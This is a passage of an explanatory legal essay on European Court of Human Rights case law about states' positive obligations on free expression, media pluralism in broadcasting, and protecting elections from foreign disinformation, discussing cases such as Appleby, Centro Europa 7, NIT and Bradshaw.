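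In *Khurshid Mustafa and Tarzibachi v. Sweden* (2008), the private party was a landlord. A couple of Iraqi origin rented a flat in a Stockholm suburb and used a satellite dish to watch programmes in Arabic and Farsi, although their lease prohibited outdoor aerials. When they refused to give up the dish, a Swedish appeal court allowed the landlord to end the tenancy, and the couple had to move out with their three children.

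The Strasbourg judges found a violation. The programmes kept the family in touch with the language and culture of the country they had left, and foreign newspapers and radio were no real substitute. The freedom to receive information covered entertainment as well as political news. The landlord had said the satellite dish was dangerous, but the Swedish courts had found no real safety problem, so the judges thought losing a home was far too heavy a consequence.

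### The town centre that belonged to a company

In 1998 some residents of Washington, in north-east England, were campaigning against a plan to build a college on the only public playing field near the town centre. Eileen Appleby and her family set up two stands at the entrance to the Galleries, a shopping mall that maps labelled as the town centre, and began collecting signatures. Security guards made them stop. A public corporation had built the mall but sold it to a private company, Postel, in 1987.

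Another campaigner wrote asking for permission and offered to pay. The manager refused, saying that Postel's policy on political and religious issues was "one of strict neutrality". Postel had allowed the Salvation Army to collect money there and British Gas to advertise. In 2001 the local council used the mall to consult residents about its own leadership, and about 8,500 people responded. English law generally let an owner eject visitors without giving a reason.

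In *Case of Appleby and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the campaigners by six votes to one. It did not think the Galleries' public origins made the state directly responsible for Postel's decision, so it considered whether the United Kingdom should have protected the campaigners from the owner. It applied what lawyers call the **essence test**, under which the question is whether a private restriction bars any effective exercise of a right or destroys its core.

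1. **The choice of place.** Article 10 does not give anyone "freedom of forum". Losing the place where one would most like to speak is therefore not enough, even if more people now gather in privately owned places.
2. **The effect on the right.** A duty may arise if the restriction prevents "any effective exercise" of freedom of expression, or if it destroys the essence of the right. The judges gave one possible example, a town in which a private body controls the whole municipality. They took it from *Marsh v. Alabama*, an American case of 1946.
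3. **The remaining alternatives.** The judges decided whether the restriction was that severe by looking at what the campaigners could still do. They could hand out leaflets on the public paths leading to the mall, campaign in the old town centre, knock on doors and approach the local media. One hypermarket manager had let them set up a stand inside his shop, although he refused the next time.
4. **The other side's rights.** Postel had property rights under the first Protocol to the Convention. The judges weighed those against the campaigners' rights. Even where a restriction destroys the essence of a right, they said only that they "would not exclude" a duty on the state to regulate property.

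The campaigners argued that the mall was the easiest and most effective place to reach people, and that the council's own use of it proved this. The old centre had far fewer visitors. But they had already gathered 3,200 letters of support, and the judges called it speculation whether a stand in the mall would have brought in more. Someone relying on the essence test must therefore show that very little of her freedom of expression is left, not just that she has lost the best audience.

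Judge Maruste dissented, arguing that public authorities could not shed their responsibility for rights by privatising the places where people exercise them. Public money had paid for the centre, and public services such as the library and the police station were in or near it. He accepted that an owner could set limits on campaigning, but objected that nobody had balanced the two sides' interests, because the law gave the owner complete discretion.

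### Why some applicants won

A newspaper has a stronger claim to control what it publishes than a shopping centre has to control expression on its premises. The applicant in *Remuszko v. Poland* (2013) had written a critical book about *Gazeta Wyborcza*, a leading Polish daily, and several newspapers refused his paid advertisements for it. He argued that Poland should have made them accept the advertisements, but he lost. The Court held that private newspapers must be free to set their own policies on advertising as well as on articles and letters. Poland had a pluralistic press, and the authorities had not stopped him from publishing or selling his book.

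Much of the difference between these results depends on whether the people affected had alternatives. The judges could name other ways for the Washington campaigners and the Polish author to reach the public, but found no equivalent to the satellite programmes. However, the Court has not applied this standard evenly. It counted the loss of national television in VgT's favour even though the association could still advertise in newspapers. Yet it told the Washington campaigners, who had lost access to the town's main gathering place, to use the channels they had left. If the Court had defined the audience in *VgT* as loosely as in *Appleby*, the association might well have lost that part of the argument.

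The private party's own right also matters. A state that orders a newspaper to print something interferes with the newspaper's freedom of expression to help someone else's, so the author in *Remuszko* was asking for an unusually intrusive remedy. The Swedish landlord and Postel both relied on property rights, but the landlord's actual interest was slight once the safety argument had failed. In the Swiss case, a statutory ban supported the company's refusal, so there was little editorial judgement to protect.

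The state's part in the restriction is harder to use as a dividing line. Parliament had banned the advertisement in *VgT*, a court had approved the eviction in the satellite case, and TVE was a public broadcaster. These facts make the state look more responsible than it did in *Appleby*. But every private refusal relies on some law. English property law allowed Postel's guards to remove the campaigners, and Polish courts had ruled in favour of newspapers that turned down the author's advertisements.

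What each side must show depends on how the European Court of Human Rights classifies the state's role. Its guide to Article 10 lists the satellite case among interferences by the state, alongside criminal convictions and bans on publication, although the judgment also mentions a positive obligation. Sweden therefore had to justify what had happened to the family, while the Washington campaigners first had to show that the state owed them a duty.

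### Information that nobody wants to give

The freedom to receive information is also limited. In *Leander v. Sweden* (1987), a carpenter who had lost a job at a naval museum after a security check wanted to see what the secret police had recorded about him. The Court held that this freedom protects access to what others "wish or may be willing to impart". The police were unwilling to share the file, so Article 10 gave him no right to see it.

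In *Guerra and Others v. Italy* (1998), the Grand Chamber applied the same limit where far more was at stake. The applicants lived about a kilometre from a chemical factory where a 1976 accident had released arsenic and put about 150 people in hospital. They complained that the authorities had not told them about the risks or what to do in an emergency. The Grand Chamber held that Article 10 did not oblige Italy to collect and spread information on its own initiative. The applicants won under Article 8 instead, because the missing information affected their private and family lives. The Grand Chamber took a similar view in *Roche v. United Kingdom* (2005), which Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2023) cites as an example of the Court's earlier, stricter approach.

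The Court relaxed that approach in *Magyar Helsinki Bizottság v. Hungary* (2016). A human rights organisation was studying how police forces appointed defence lawyers, and two police departments refused to give it the lawyers' names and the number of appointments each had received. The Grand Chamber found a violation. It still declined to recognise a general right to official information. But a state may have to disclose information if a court has ordered it to, or if someone needs the information in order to exercise freedom of expression. To decide whether someone does, the judges consider:

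- the purpose of the request;
- the nature of the information, which should be of public interest;
- the role of the person asking, such as a journalist or a public watchdog;
- whether the information is ready and available.

This exception covers information the state holds. It does not oblige a private company to reveal information it holds or answer a question.

The limit does not protect a private party who blocks communication between a willing speaker and a willing listener. The landlord's refusal did this, because foreign broadcasters wanted to send their programmes and the family in Stockholm wanted to watch them. If a broadcaster had stopped making programmes in Farsi, the family could not have relied on *Leander* to demand more. An AI assistant that leaves out a newspaper's reporting might resemble either the landlord or the broadcaster that stops making programmes.

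### Is the test too vague?

Critics say that nobody can predict when the duty will arise, and that applicants too rarely benefit from it. *States' positive obligation to create a favourable environment for participation* argues in detail against the principle from *Dink*. Its author finds it unclear whether the principle is a separate duty or another name for protecting journalists from violence, and says it requires "either very little of States or very much". Based on the judgments alone, it may require little more than preventing and investigating attacks. Recommendations by the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, extend it to media pluralism, data protection and media literacy.

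The Court also passed up chances to explain its reasoning in three of the Azerbaijani cases. It repeated the principle but declined to examine the expression complaint separately, because it had already found violations of other articles on the same facts. In one of those cases, which concerned a murdered journalist, two judges objected that a finding about the right to life did not capture the damage such a murder does to democracy.

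*Appleby* was criticised for a different reason, that the Court had given too much weight to ownership. Mead (2003) accused the Court, in the title of *Strasbourg Succumbs to the Temptation*, of making "a God of the Right of Property". The essence test is hard to satisfy, and none of the successful applicants described here won by meeting it. The producer, the animal-protection association and the family in Stockholm all had other ways to express themselves or receive information, but the judges still found violations.

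The main defence of the Court's approach is that a flexible test leaves room for other people's rights. Artūrs Kučs, whose chapter Pajuste (2025) presents in *Introduction to Part II*, lists factors that the judges weigh differently from case to case, including the value of the speech to public debate, the extent of the restriction, the alternatives and the rights on the other side. A fixed rule in favour of speakers would have to apply to newspapers as well as shopping malls, however good the owners' reasons. In *Appleby* the British government warned against an "ill-defined concept of 'quasi-public' land" and asked whether theatres and museums would have to admit campaigners too. The campaigners answered that carefully drafted legislation could exempt a theatre.

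Another question is who should write the rules, because judges who tell a state exactly how to meet a positive obligation come close to legislating. The legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova has raised this problem about positive obligations in general.

These are good reasons to let governments choose the means, but weaker reasons to leave it unclear when a duty exists. The Court could say how much of an audience a speaker must lose before the essence of the right is at risk, and still let each parliament decide whether to regulate owners, create a complaints procedure or do something else. The only example the Court gave in *Appleby* is a company town, which very few disputes will resemble.

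## What must a state do to keep the media plural?

In *Appleby* and the other private disputes, the European Court of Human Rights asked how much one speaker or listener had lost. In cases about television and radio, it has also considered the range of views available to a whole country. It has held that a state must organise broadcasting so that the public gets a real variety of opinion, which demands much more of a government than protecting a march from disruption. Oddly, the judges called the state the guarantor of pluralism in a case where the government was barring everyone else from broadcasting.

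### Austria's monopoly

In 1978 an association of owners and residents on a Linz housing estate of 458 flats and 30 businesses applied for a licence to run its own cable television network. The authorities refused because Austrian law reserved broadcasting for the public Austrian Broadcasting Corporation. Four other applicants later complained in Strasbourg about the same monopoly. They included the politician Jörg Haider and a group that wanted to broadcast in German and Slovene in southern Carinthia.

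Austria argued that the monopoly protected pluralism. The law required the corporation to report objectively and reflect diverse opinions, and the government said it could enforce those requirements only under a monopoly. It added that the country was too small for many stations, so private monopolies would soon replace the public one.

In *Informationsverein Lentia and Others v. Austria* (1993), the judges agreed that a state may use licensing to improve the balance of programmes. They described the state as the "ultimate guarantor" of pluralism, especially in broadcasting, because programmes often reach very large audiences. But they unanimously found that Austria's public monopoly violated freedom of expression. They reasoned that a public monopoly restricts expression more than any other way of securing pluralism, and that other countries used less restrictive measures. Some licensed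 private stations on condition that they carried varied content. Countries of Austria's size had both public and private stations, with rules to prevent private monopolies.

The judges therefore used the idea of the state as guarantor of media pluralism to explain what Austria was allowed to aim for, and then held that Austria had gone too far. They did not have to decide whether a state that did not regulate broadcasting at all would break the Convention.

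### Moldova's national channel

The Court found a breach of the positive duty in *Manole and Others v. Moldova* (2009). The Party of Communists won 71 of the 101 seats in Moldova's parliament in 2001. Journalists at the national television channel said they had to give the ruling party a disproportionate share of airtime and the opposition little or none. In 2002 they went on strike and barricaded themselves in the building. Special forces stormed it, and the journalists lost their jobs. Nine journalists, editors and producers took the case to Strasbourg (Voorhoof 2009, *Case of Manole a.o. v Moldova*).

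For most of that period, no other Moldovan channel reached the whole country. About 60% of the population lived in rural areas with little or no access to cable, satellite or newspapers. The judges concluded that the authorities had a "strong positive obligation" to create conditions in which the channel could report accurately and reflect the full range of political opinion. Moldova had failed to meet this obligation because its laws did not protect the channel's senior managers, and therefore its editorial policy, from government control. KHPG, a Ukrainian human rights group, quotes the ruling as a lesson for Ukraine.

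The danger to pluralism in this case came from the government. Moldova had a positive obligation to pass laws that would stop its own politicians from interfering in the newsroom, so the judgment contains little about private power.

### Ten years without a frequency

*Centro Europa 7 S.r.l. and Di Stefano v. Italy* (2012) centred on private power. In 1976 Italy's Constitutional Court ended the state broadcaster RAI's monopoly on local television. By 1984 a private group, Mediaset, had three national channels and, together with RAI, dominated the market. The Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the law could not let one company hold that many. The Court reasoned that people had a right to information from several competing sources, and that a public broadcaster could not secure that right alone if one company dominated the private sector. The following year, 57% of voters rejected a proposal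 to stop any private entrepreneur from controlling more than one channel.

In 1997, Parliament barred any operator from holding more than 20% of the national channels and set up a regulator to plan the distribution of frequencies. Centro Europa 7, a company in Rome, won a national licence in July 1999 after a public tender, which entitled it to three frequencies covering 80% of the country. The company said it leased more than 20,000 square metres of studios so that it could start quickly.

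Centro Europa 7 then waited almost ten years for its frequencies, because other channels were still using them. The 1997 law let channels above the limit continue for a transitional period but gave no end date. In 2002 the Constitutional Court set a deadline of 31 December 2003. A week before that deadline, a government decree extended the period. A 2004 law extended it again, until a plan for digital television took effect, but set no date for the plan. Retequattro, a Mediaset channel, therefore kept frequencies that it should have given up to Centro Europa 7. Mediaset belonged to Silvio Berlusconi, who was Italy's prime minister when these extensions passed.

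Centro Europa 7 sued repeatedly in Italy. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2008 that a state could not give a broadcaster a licence and then leave it without frequencies under rules that favoured the existing channels. Centro Europa 7 finally received a single channel and began broadcasting on 30 June 2009. The company had asked for more than €2 billion in compensation, based on Retequattro's profits, and Italy's highest administrative court awarded it about €1 million.

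The Grand Chamber in Strasbourg found, by sixteen votes to one, that Italy had violated Article 10. The company's broadcasting licence was useless without frequencies. The court reasoned that Convention rights must be "practical and effective", so Italy had interfered with the company's freedom of expression even though it had never refused permission to broadcast.

The judges also said that pluralism requires effective market access for newcomers, so that programmes as a whole reflect the variety of opinions in society as far as possible. Having several channels and a theoretical chance to enter the market is not enough. If a state lets a powerful economic or political group dominate broadcasting, that group can put pressure on broadcasters and eventually restrict their editorial freedom. A state therefore has a positive obligation to create "an appropriate legislative and administrative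 framework to guarantee effective pluralism".

Italy's framework failed because nobody could tell when the transitional period would end. The laws tied its end to events with unpredictable dates, the authorities missed the deadlines they did have, and the company had no effective way to make them obey. The Court noted that this had reduced competition in television and held that Italy had breached its positive obligation.

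### What the company won

The principle is broad, but the judges applied it to unusually favourable facts. Centro Europa 7 already had a licence, and a law and several court rulings supported its claim. The Grand Chamber found the law too unpredictable, so it expressly declined to examine whether the extensions had a legitimate aim or were necessary. It did not say how large a share of the market one owner may hold. An applicant without a licence who complained only that Mediaset was too powerful would have had a much harder case.

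The remedy was also limited. The Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal group that intervened in the case, had suggested that the Court order Italy to reform its broadcasting system. The judges instead awarded €10 million in damages, by nine votes to eight, plus costs. Three of the eight who opposed the award agreed that Italy had broken the Convention but wanted an expert to value the company's losses first. Judge Steiner, who dissented on the violation, thought the company had applied too late. Mediaset still had all three channels after the judgment, according to the Justice Initiative's *Italy's Failed Media Policies under Judicial Scrutiny*, and the laws had given it a head start in digital television.

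The Italian government also pointed out that Centro Europa 7 was by then showing horror films and adult films to customers with its decoder. The judges did not respond to this. Their reasoning concerned access to the market, and a newcomer does not have to prove that its programmes will improve political debate.

### Keeping paid politics off television

Pluralism can also justify restrictions on speakers. The Swiss animal-protection association VgT won a case in 2001 against a ban on political advertising. A British group, Animal Defenders International, brought a very similar complaint after the body that vetted television advertisements rejected its advertisement under the Communications Act 2003, which bans political advertising on television and radio. In the advertisement, a girl played a primate in a cage while a voice described the ill-treatment of primates. The state won this case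 by nine votes to eight. Voorhoof (2013), in *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom*, calls the judgment controversial.

The majority gave considerable weight to the findings of Parliament and the British courts, which had both examined the ban and found it necessary. According to *ECtHR Dismisses Animal Defenders “Political Advertising” Art.10 application* (2013), it also relied on how specifically the ban addressed the risk that money would distort public debate, and on the lack of a European consensus about how to regulate political advertising. The group could still advertise in newspapers and online. Britain had considered narrower rules, such as limits on spending, but feared that wealthy interests would evade them by setting up campaign groups as fronts.

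Ó Fathaigh (2013), in *Case Law Strasbourg Animal Defenders v UK*, describes this as a new method of reviewing blanket bans. If a legislature has good general reasons for a rule, the judges give less weight to how the rule affects the applicant. A small charity's lack of money therefore helps it less than it helped VgT.

Five of the eight dissenters, including Ziemele and Sajó, could not see why nearly the same ban was unnecessary in Switzerland but necessary in Britain. The British ban, intended to protect small groups from being outspent, had stopped a small group from competing at all. The five also warned that judges who concentrate on positive obligations can lose sight of the state's basic duty not to interfere.

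The dissenters are more persuasive about consistency. A careful parliamentary debate is evidence that a government took the problem seriously, but it does not by itself show that the advertisement about primates threatened anybody. The majority's best argument is that a general ban spares a regulator from having to make a politically sensitive judgement in every case about which campaigners are rich enough to be dangerous.

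### Taking an opposition channel off the air

Moldova restricted a broadcaster far more severely in *NIT S.R.L. v. the Republic of Moldova* (2022). After the trouble at its national channel, the country had adopted an Audiovisual Code in 2006 with advice from Council of Europe experts. The code required both private and public broadcasters to give political parties balanced airtime. This requirement concerned internal pluralism, within each channel, whereas the Italian case concerned external pluralism, across channels.

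NIT, one of five channels with national coverage, supported the Communists, who went into opposition in 2009. Between 2009 and 2011 the regulator penalised it eleven times, mostly for biased news and for giving people no chance to answer accusations. The penalties included warnings, fines of about €330, bans on advertising and a five-day suspension. The courts overturned three of the penalties on procedural grounds.

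In the spring of 2012 the regulator monitored the main news bulletins of all the national channels for five days, timing the coverage each party received. NIT covered the Communists positively or neutrally and the governing alliance mostly negatively. Its bulletins had compared one of the alliance's leaders to Hitler and called the leaders criminals and bandits. The regulator revoked NIT's licence on 5 April.

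NIT said the government was punishing an opposition channel. The Grand Chamber found no violation. It did not accept Moldova's claim that the penalty protected national security, but it accepted the aim of giving viewers impartial and varied political news. It noted that:

- few national frequencies were available before Moldova switched to digital television;
- the regulator applied the balance rules only to news bulletins, and a channel could meet them by offering a right of reply;
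- six of the regulator's nine members had taken office before the change of government;
- NIT could publish online, as it did until 2014, and could apply for a new licence after a year.

The judges also said that a court should consider internal and external pluralism together, because one channel's bias may matter less if other channels offer different views. States have wide discretion in choosing how to secure pluralism, but this discretion narrows as the restriction on editorial freedom becomes more serious.

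In a dissent available on the legal database Lexploria, some of the judges argued that strict rules on internal pluralism need closer scrutiny than softer systems, which combine structural safeguards with lighter duties of balance. They also regarded the loss of the licence as a prior restraint, because it blocked future broadcasts before anyone knew what they would contain. They thought the majority had neglected the changes digital media had brought.

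The internet causes a problem for the majority's reasoning, because the majority used it to make the penalty look milder but said little about whether it also made the rule less necessary. If the internet was a good substitute for television, Moldovan viewers could find other opinions there and had less need for strict balance on NIT. If it was a poor substitute, NIT had lost most of its audience, as the company maintained.

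### Permission and obligation

The judgments in *NIT* and *Animal Defenders* found that the Convention allows the rules at issue, but they do not oblige other countries to adopt them. The Court's survey for *NIT* covered 34 states, nearly all of which required public broadcasters to respect political pluralism. Twenty of the states or local jurisdictions also imposed that duty on private broadcasters, and fifteen did not. The judges said that Article 10 "does not impose a particular model".

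The state's obligation concerns what the media system achieves overall. Under the principles from *Manole*, which the European Court of Human Rights repeated in 2022, the public must have access through television to impartial and accurate information and to a range of opinions, and journalists must be free to provide both. According to a Council of Europe digest of standards, a country does not need a public broadcaster if it can secure balanced news by other means. If it creates one, it must ensure that the service is pluralistic.

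The case law makes this obligation harder to enforce than it sounds, for two reasons. The judges acknowledged in *NIT* that they had developed their standards "chiefly or exclusively" in cases about unjustified state interference. And the successful applicants in Austria, Moldova and Italy were all journalists or would-be broadcasters. The judges cited the public's right to receive information in support of their claims, but none of the three cases came from a viewer who simply found television one-sided.

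### Germany's stronger duty

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned from the public's interest much earlier. In 1960 Konrad Adenauer's federal government founded a company to run a second television channel, and several of the Länder, the German states, sued. The court ruled against the federal government in 1961, partly because broadcasting was mainly a matter for the Länder. It also held that the constitution's guarantee of free broadcasting forbids giving control of broadcasting to the state or to any one social group, and that the important groups in society must have a say in the organisations that run it.

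That judgment relied on the conditions of the time. Newspapers with different political leanings competed with one another, whereas few frequencies were available and television was extremely expensive. In 1981, after the Saarland had legislated for private broadcasting, the judges ruled that legislation would still be necessary if those conditions changed. Even with plenty of channels, a free market might not produce a fair range of opinion, and once one group had gained power over opinion, it would be difficult to reverse.

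German legislators may choose internal or external pluralism, but they may not leave pluralism to chance. Under external pluralism, each broadcaster must still report accurately and meet minimum standards. German judges describe broadcasting freedom as a "serving" freedom, which exists mainly so that people can form their opinions freely. Legislators therefore have a duty to prevent domination before it happens. The Strasbourg court usually reviews what a state has already done and gives it more latitude.

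The doctrine gives broadcasters a weaker claim against regulation, because a company that holds its freedom for the public's benefit cannot so easily object when a legislature tells it how to serve the public. The European Court of Human Rights instead starts from the broadcaster's own right of expression and asks the state to justify each restriction.

In 2021, Germany's Constitutional Court applied its doctrine to the internet in a decision about the monthly fee that funds public broadcasting. The Länder had agreed to raise the fee from €17.50 to €18.36, but the treaty needed the consent of all sixteen, and Saxony-Anhalt did not approve it. The Court held that Saxony-Anhalt's failure to approve the treaty violated the public broadcasters' freedom, and it put the increase into effect provisionally.

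Repeating an argument from a 2018 judgment, the court reasoned that the economics of online platforms encourage concentration among those who produce, distribute and pass on content. Algorithms can also tailor content to users' interests and so reinforce the opinions they already hold. The judges mentioned filter bubbles, fake news and deepfakes, and concluded that public broadcasters had become more important as a reliable counterweight.

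The Constitutional Court treated the power of platforms as a reason to fund an alternative, but it did not order legislators to regulate the platforms. German regulators have since made decisions about AI search under legislation, which can go further than the constitution requires.

### Why television and not newspapers?

Courts have given four main reasons for regulating broadcasters more heavily than newspapers, and they have not aged equally well.

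- Scarce frequencies were the most technical reason. Italy's Constitutional Court accepted it in 1974 as a justification for RAI's monopoly, and American courts used it too. By 1993 Austria itself conceded that it no longer justified a monopoly. It still counted in *NIT*, but only because Moldova had not yet gone digital.
- High cost kept most people from starting a television station. This also depended on technology, though less completely. Digital distribution is cheap, but a national news organisation still needs many journalists, and a company with an established audience has an advantage that better equipment does not remove.
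- Immediacy refers to how television and radio reach people at home, often at the same moment. In *Animal Defenders* the majority thought that online information lacked the same simultaneous effect because users choose what to look at. That was a judgement about media habits in 2013, and those habits can change.
- Power to persuade comes from the combination of sound and images, which can convey meanings that print cannot. It depends on how audiences respond, so researchers can test it for any medium. The Strasbourg judges have mostly assumed it by citing their own earlier cases.

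Germany's 1981 argument about lasting dominance does not depend on any of these reasons, since a market can become concentrated whatever technology it uses. The European Court's concern with presentation also extends beyond broadcasting. In *Stoll v. Switzerland* (2007), a newspaper case, it observed that the media inform people and can also suggest, through the way they present information, how to assess it.

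## Do elections call for stronger protection?

In 2022, three British members of Parliament, Ben Bradshaw (Labour), Caroline Lucas (Green) and Alyn Smith (Scottish National Party), complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Russia had interfered in British votes and that their government had done too little about it. In *Case of Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2025), the court accepted that a state may have to protect its elections against a hostile foreign state, but it ruled unanimously against the MPs.

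### Two parliamentary reports

The evidence came mainly from two committees of the British Parliament. In a February 2019 report on disinformation, the House of Commons committee on digital, culture, media and sport cited researchers who had found 261 clearly anti-EU articles about the 2016 referendum in Kremlin-aligned media, mainly RT and Sputnik. Social media users could have seen those articles up to 134 million times, compared with 33 million for everything shared from the website of Vote Leave, which campaigned to leave the EU. These figures are potential views, so they don't show how many people read the articles or whether anyone changed a vote.

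Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies, sent its report on Russia to the prime minister in October 2019. He had not cleared it for publication when Parliament dissolved for the December election, and it came out only in July 2020. The committee said the government appeared not to have "seen or sought evidence" of successful interference. American agencies had assessed Russian interference within two months of the 2016 presidential election, but the committee had received no such assessment of the Brexit referendum.

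The government replied that Russian actors had "almost certainly" tried to interfere in the 2019 general election by spreading leaked government documents online. It saw no need to look back at the referendum.

The three MPs wanted an independent investigation and better laws. They complained, for example, that online political advertisements did not have to show who had paid for them. The High Court twice refused to let the case proceed, partly because it saw no sign that Russia had affected anyone's right to vote.

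### What the right to free elections covers

Article 3 of Protocol No. 1, an addition to the Convention, is unusual because it begins with what states must do. They promise to hold regular elections in which people vote in secret and can freely express their opinion when choosing a legislature. The article explicitly sets out a duty to act, which the judges in *Plattform* had to infer from a right of assembly.

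But the article concerns the choice of a legislature. It doesn't usually cover presidential elections or, in principle, referendums, and the Council of Europe's *Relevant human rights and principles* says it generally excludes local elections too. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the 2024 presidential election over manipulation on social media. When one of the candidates, Călin Georgescu, complained to the Strasbourg court, it rejected his complaint because the article didn't cover the election, and didn't rule on whether the annulment was justified. The British MPs had to rely on the 2019 general election for the same reason, although much of their evidence concerned the referendum.

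The British government argued that the Court had mostly found violations where a state had stopped people from voting or standing for election, broken its own electoral law or failed to provide a fair complaints system. The judges agreed with this description but held that the article also covers how political opinions and information circulate before a vote.

The MPs relied on *Communist Party of Russia and Others v. Russia* (2012), in which opposition parties and candidates complained that the main television stations had covered the 2003 parliamentary campaign unfairly. The Court had held that Russia had a duty to open the media to different viewpoints, but had met it by securing some visibility for the opposition. The MPs argued that voters should be protected from foreign pressure as well as domestic pressure.

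The judges accepted that the article may require protective measures if there is a real risk that a hostile state's interference will impair the "very essence" of voters' rights and make those rights ineffective. The government must then keep its measures under review. This threshold resembles the essence test in *Appleby*, but it is harder to apply. The judges in *Appleby* could list the other places where the campaigners could collect signatures, but nobody can check how much free choice an electorate has left that way.

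The MPs also wanted a separate duty to investigate. The Court recognises such a duty for killings and torture, where an investigation should make it possible to identify and punish those responsible, but it declined to create one for elections. A government could still break the article by flagrantly ignoring credible allegations, if this left it unable to protect voters.

### Why Britain had done enough

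The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the Russian interference was intense enough that it could impair the essence of the right to free elections. Whether it actually did also depended on Britain's defences, and the court gave the government a wide margin of appreciation in choosing them.

One reason was that the effects are hard to measure. Many things influence how people vote, and the Intelligence and Security Committee had called the impact of Russia's efforts "difficult – if not impossible – to assess". The judges said this uncertainty should not stop states from acting, but it makes it hard to hold that a state needed any particular measure. Another reason was that governments do not agree on what the law should require, although they agree that foreign interference is dangerous and that they need the cooperation of other countries and social media companies.

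The judges found shortcomings in Britain's initial response, but thought two thorough investigations and three new laws had made up for them. The Elections Act 2022 requires online campaign material to name its promoter. The National Security Act 2023 makes foreign interference a crime and sets up a register of foreign influence. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires technology companies to act against illegal content, including foreign interference. The government had also created a disinformation unit and a taskforce on defending democracy.

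The judges were generous to the government on this point. The two investigations were the parliamentary reports the MPs relied on, and both committees had criticised the government for failing to look into the matter properly. All three laws received royal assent after the MPs applied to Strasbourg on 22 March 2022. The judges therefore credited Britain mostly for what it did after the election. That makes sense if the aim is to protect future voters, but it does little to show whether the government had protected voters in 2019.

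### When protection becomes censorship

The judges also warned that measures against disinformation can breach Article 10. Both false information and laws that suppress it may interfere with people's right to receive information. Governments therefore have to design such measures carefully, above all before an election, and courts must consider the risk that a government will use them to influence its own election. The judgment cites *Kobaliya and Others v. Russia* (2024), in which the Court held that Russia had violated freedom of expression and association by making organisations, media outlets and individuals label themselves "foreign agents".

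An approaching election can strengthen the case for restricting speech as well as the case for protecting it. *Disinformation and Democracy on the Docket* (Pentney and Shattock, 2025) discusses *Bowman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), in which the authorities prosecuted a campaigner who had distributed 25,000 anti-abortion leaflets before a general election. They charged her with exceeding a £5 limit on spending to promote a candidate. The European Court of Human Rights said that states may sometimes impose limits before an election that would normally be unacceptable, for example to keep candidates on an equal footing. But it ruled in her favour because this limit was so low that it amounted to a total barrier.

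Two Polish cases show how hard it is to predict the Strasbourg court's rulings on false election speech. In *Brzeziński v. Poland* (2019), a candidate had made false claims about his opponents in a brochure. Polish courts banned the brochure and ordered him to apologise and publish corrections. The Strasbourg court found that this violated his freedom of expression, because such penalties could deter people from political debate. In *Staniszewski v. Poland* (2021), a journalist had published false statements about a mayor who was running for re-election. He lost in Strasbourg, having neither shown that the statements were true nor challenged the Polish courts' findings that they were false.

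### Forbidden, permitted and required

Judge András Jakab agreed with the result in *Bradshaw* but wanted clearer standards. He divided the measures a state might take against foreign interference into three classes:

- **Forbidden measures** violate the Convention, as "foreign agent" laws do.
- **Permitted measures** are acceptable if they are proportionate, but a state need not adopt them.
- **Required measures** are positive obligations under the right to free elections.

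Jakab thought the Court had given too little guidance on the class of measures required. The Court lists Britain's new laws with approval but doesn't say whether a country without them would be in breach. For example, a government that has no rule on naming the promoters of online campaign material cannot tell from *Bradshaw* whether it needs one.

Jakab also argued that digital disinformation can create so much "noise" that it violates the right to receive information. The majority in *Animal Defenders* had regarded the internet as less powerful than broadcasting, but he thought this was no longer true. He opposed filtering content before publication, but suggested labelling accounts as real people, organisations or bots, delaying posts by a few hours, and giving researchers access to platforms' data. He added that disinformation campaigns were deliberately infecting AI chatbots, and that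 states needed to make providers take special precautions.

Jakab then wrote that none of his proposals follows directly from the Convention, but that states must weigh such options openly and update their rules regularly. That duty concerns how a government makes decisions, so it would not oblige Britain to adopt any particular rule for chatbots. Jakab was also writing only for himself, so the duty he described does not bind Britain.

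John-Hopkins (2026) develops the idea of noise with similar caution in *Free Elections and “Turning Down the Noise” on Online Platforms*. He would let users see who is speaking, who paid for a message and why it reached them, and turn down automated or recommended material. He does not want a right to truth or to protection from disagreement.

### Who may bring such a case?

People can complain to the Strasbourg court that a state has broken the Convention only if they are victims of the alleged breach themselves. The British government said that the three MPs were not victims, because they were suing on behalf of the public.

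The judges said that, in principle, anyone entitled to vote or stand could be a victim of a failure to protect elections, but applicants need "reasonable and convincing evidence" that interference was likely to impair the essence of the right. Because they found no violation, the judges did not decide whether the MPs were victims. De Naeyer (2026), in *The Bradshaw Show*, takes their long discussion of the case as a sign that representatives may be able to bring similar claims, though the Court can still reject them.

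Jakab compared the problem to secret surveillance because in both, people often cannot find out how a covert operation has affected them. He pointed out that the more proof the Court demands from applicants, the stronger the argument for making the state investigate. The judgment requires that proof but creates no separate duty to investigate, so voters must rely on parliamentary committees, journalists and leaks.

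The MPs asked the European Court of Human Rights to refer the case to its Grand Chamber, which could have reconsidered the judgment. The Court refused, and its record of the case lists the judgment as final from 8 December 2025. The refusal left the judgment in force without settling whether the seven judges had reasoned correctly.

Lawyers on both sides expect the judgment to have wider effects. Leigh Day's *Foreign Interference and the Future of Free Elections* (2025), from the MPs' solicitors, calls the judgment a powerful message that the whole information environment around elections needs active protection. Panopticon's *Russian bots and the expansion of human rights law to keep pace*, by one of the government's barristers, predicts that claimants will test whether the Court will extend human rights duties as technology changes.

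### Did the Court do too little?

Katie Pentney and Ethan Shattock, writing before the judgment, criticized the earlier case law for concentrating on individual candidates and neglecting the electorate. They also objected that it relied on investigating problems after a vote, when the damage had been done, and did not explain how to reconcile free elections with free expression. In one of their examples, the Court dismissed a Ukrainian candidate's complaint about irregularities because he had lost by 10,000 votes and had not shown that the irregularities affected the result. That approach is workable for miscounted ballots but not for false stories, because nobody can count the votes they change.

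*Bradshaw* partly met these criticisms by recognising a duty to protect the electorate in advance. But Pentney, who had earlier criticised the vagueness of the "favourable environment" principle, thinks governments still don't know when the duty exists or how to fulfil it. Her *Disinformation, foreign interference and the right to free elections before the ECtHR* (2026) also argues that the evidence required of claimants may be impossible to obtain, while a state can satisfy the Court fairly easily.

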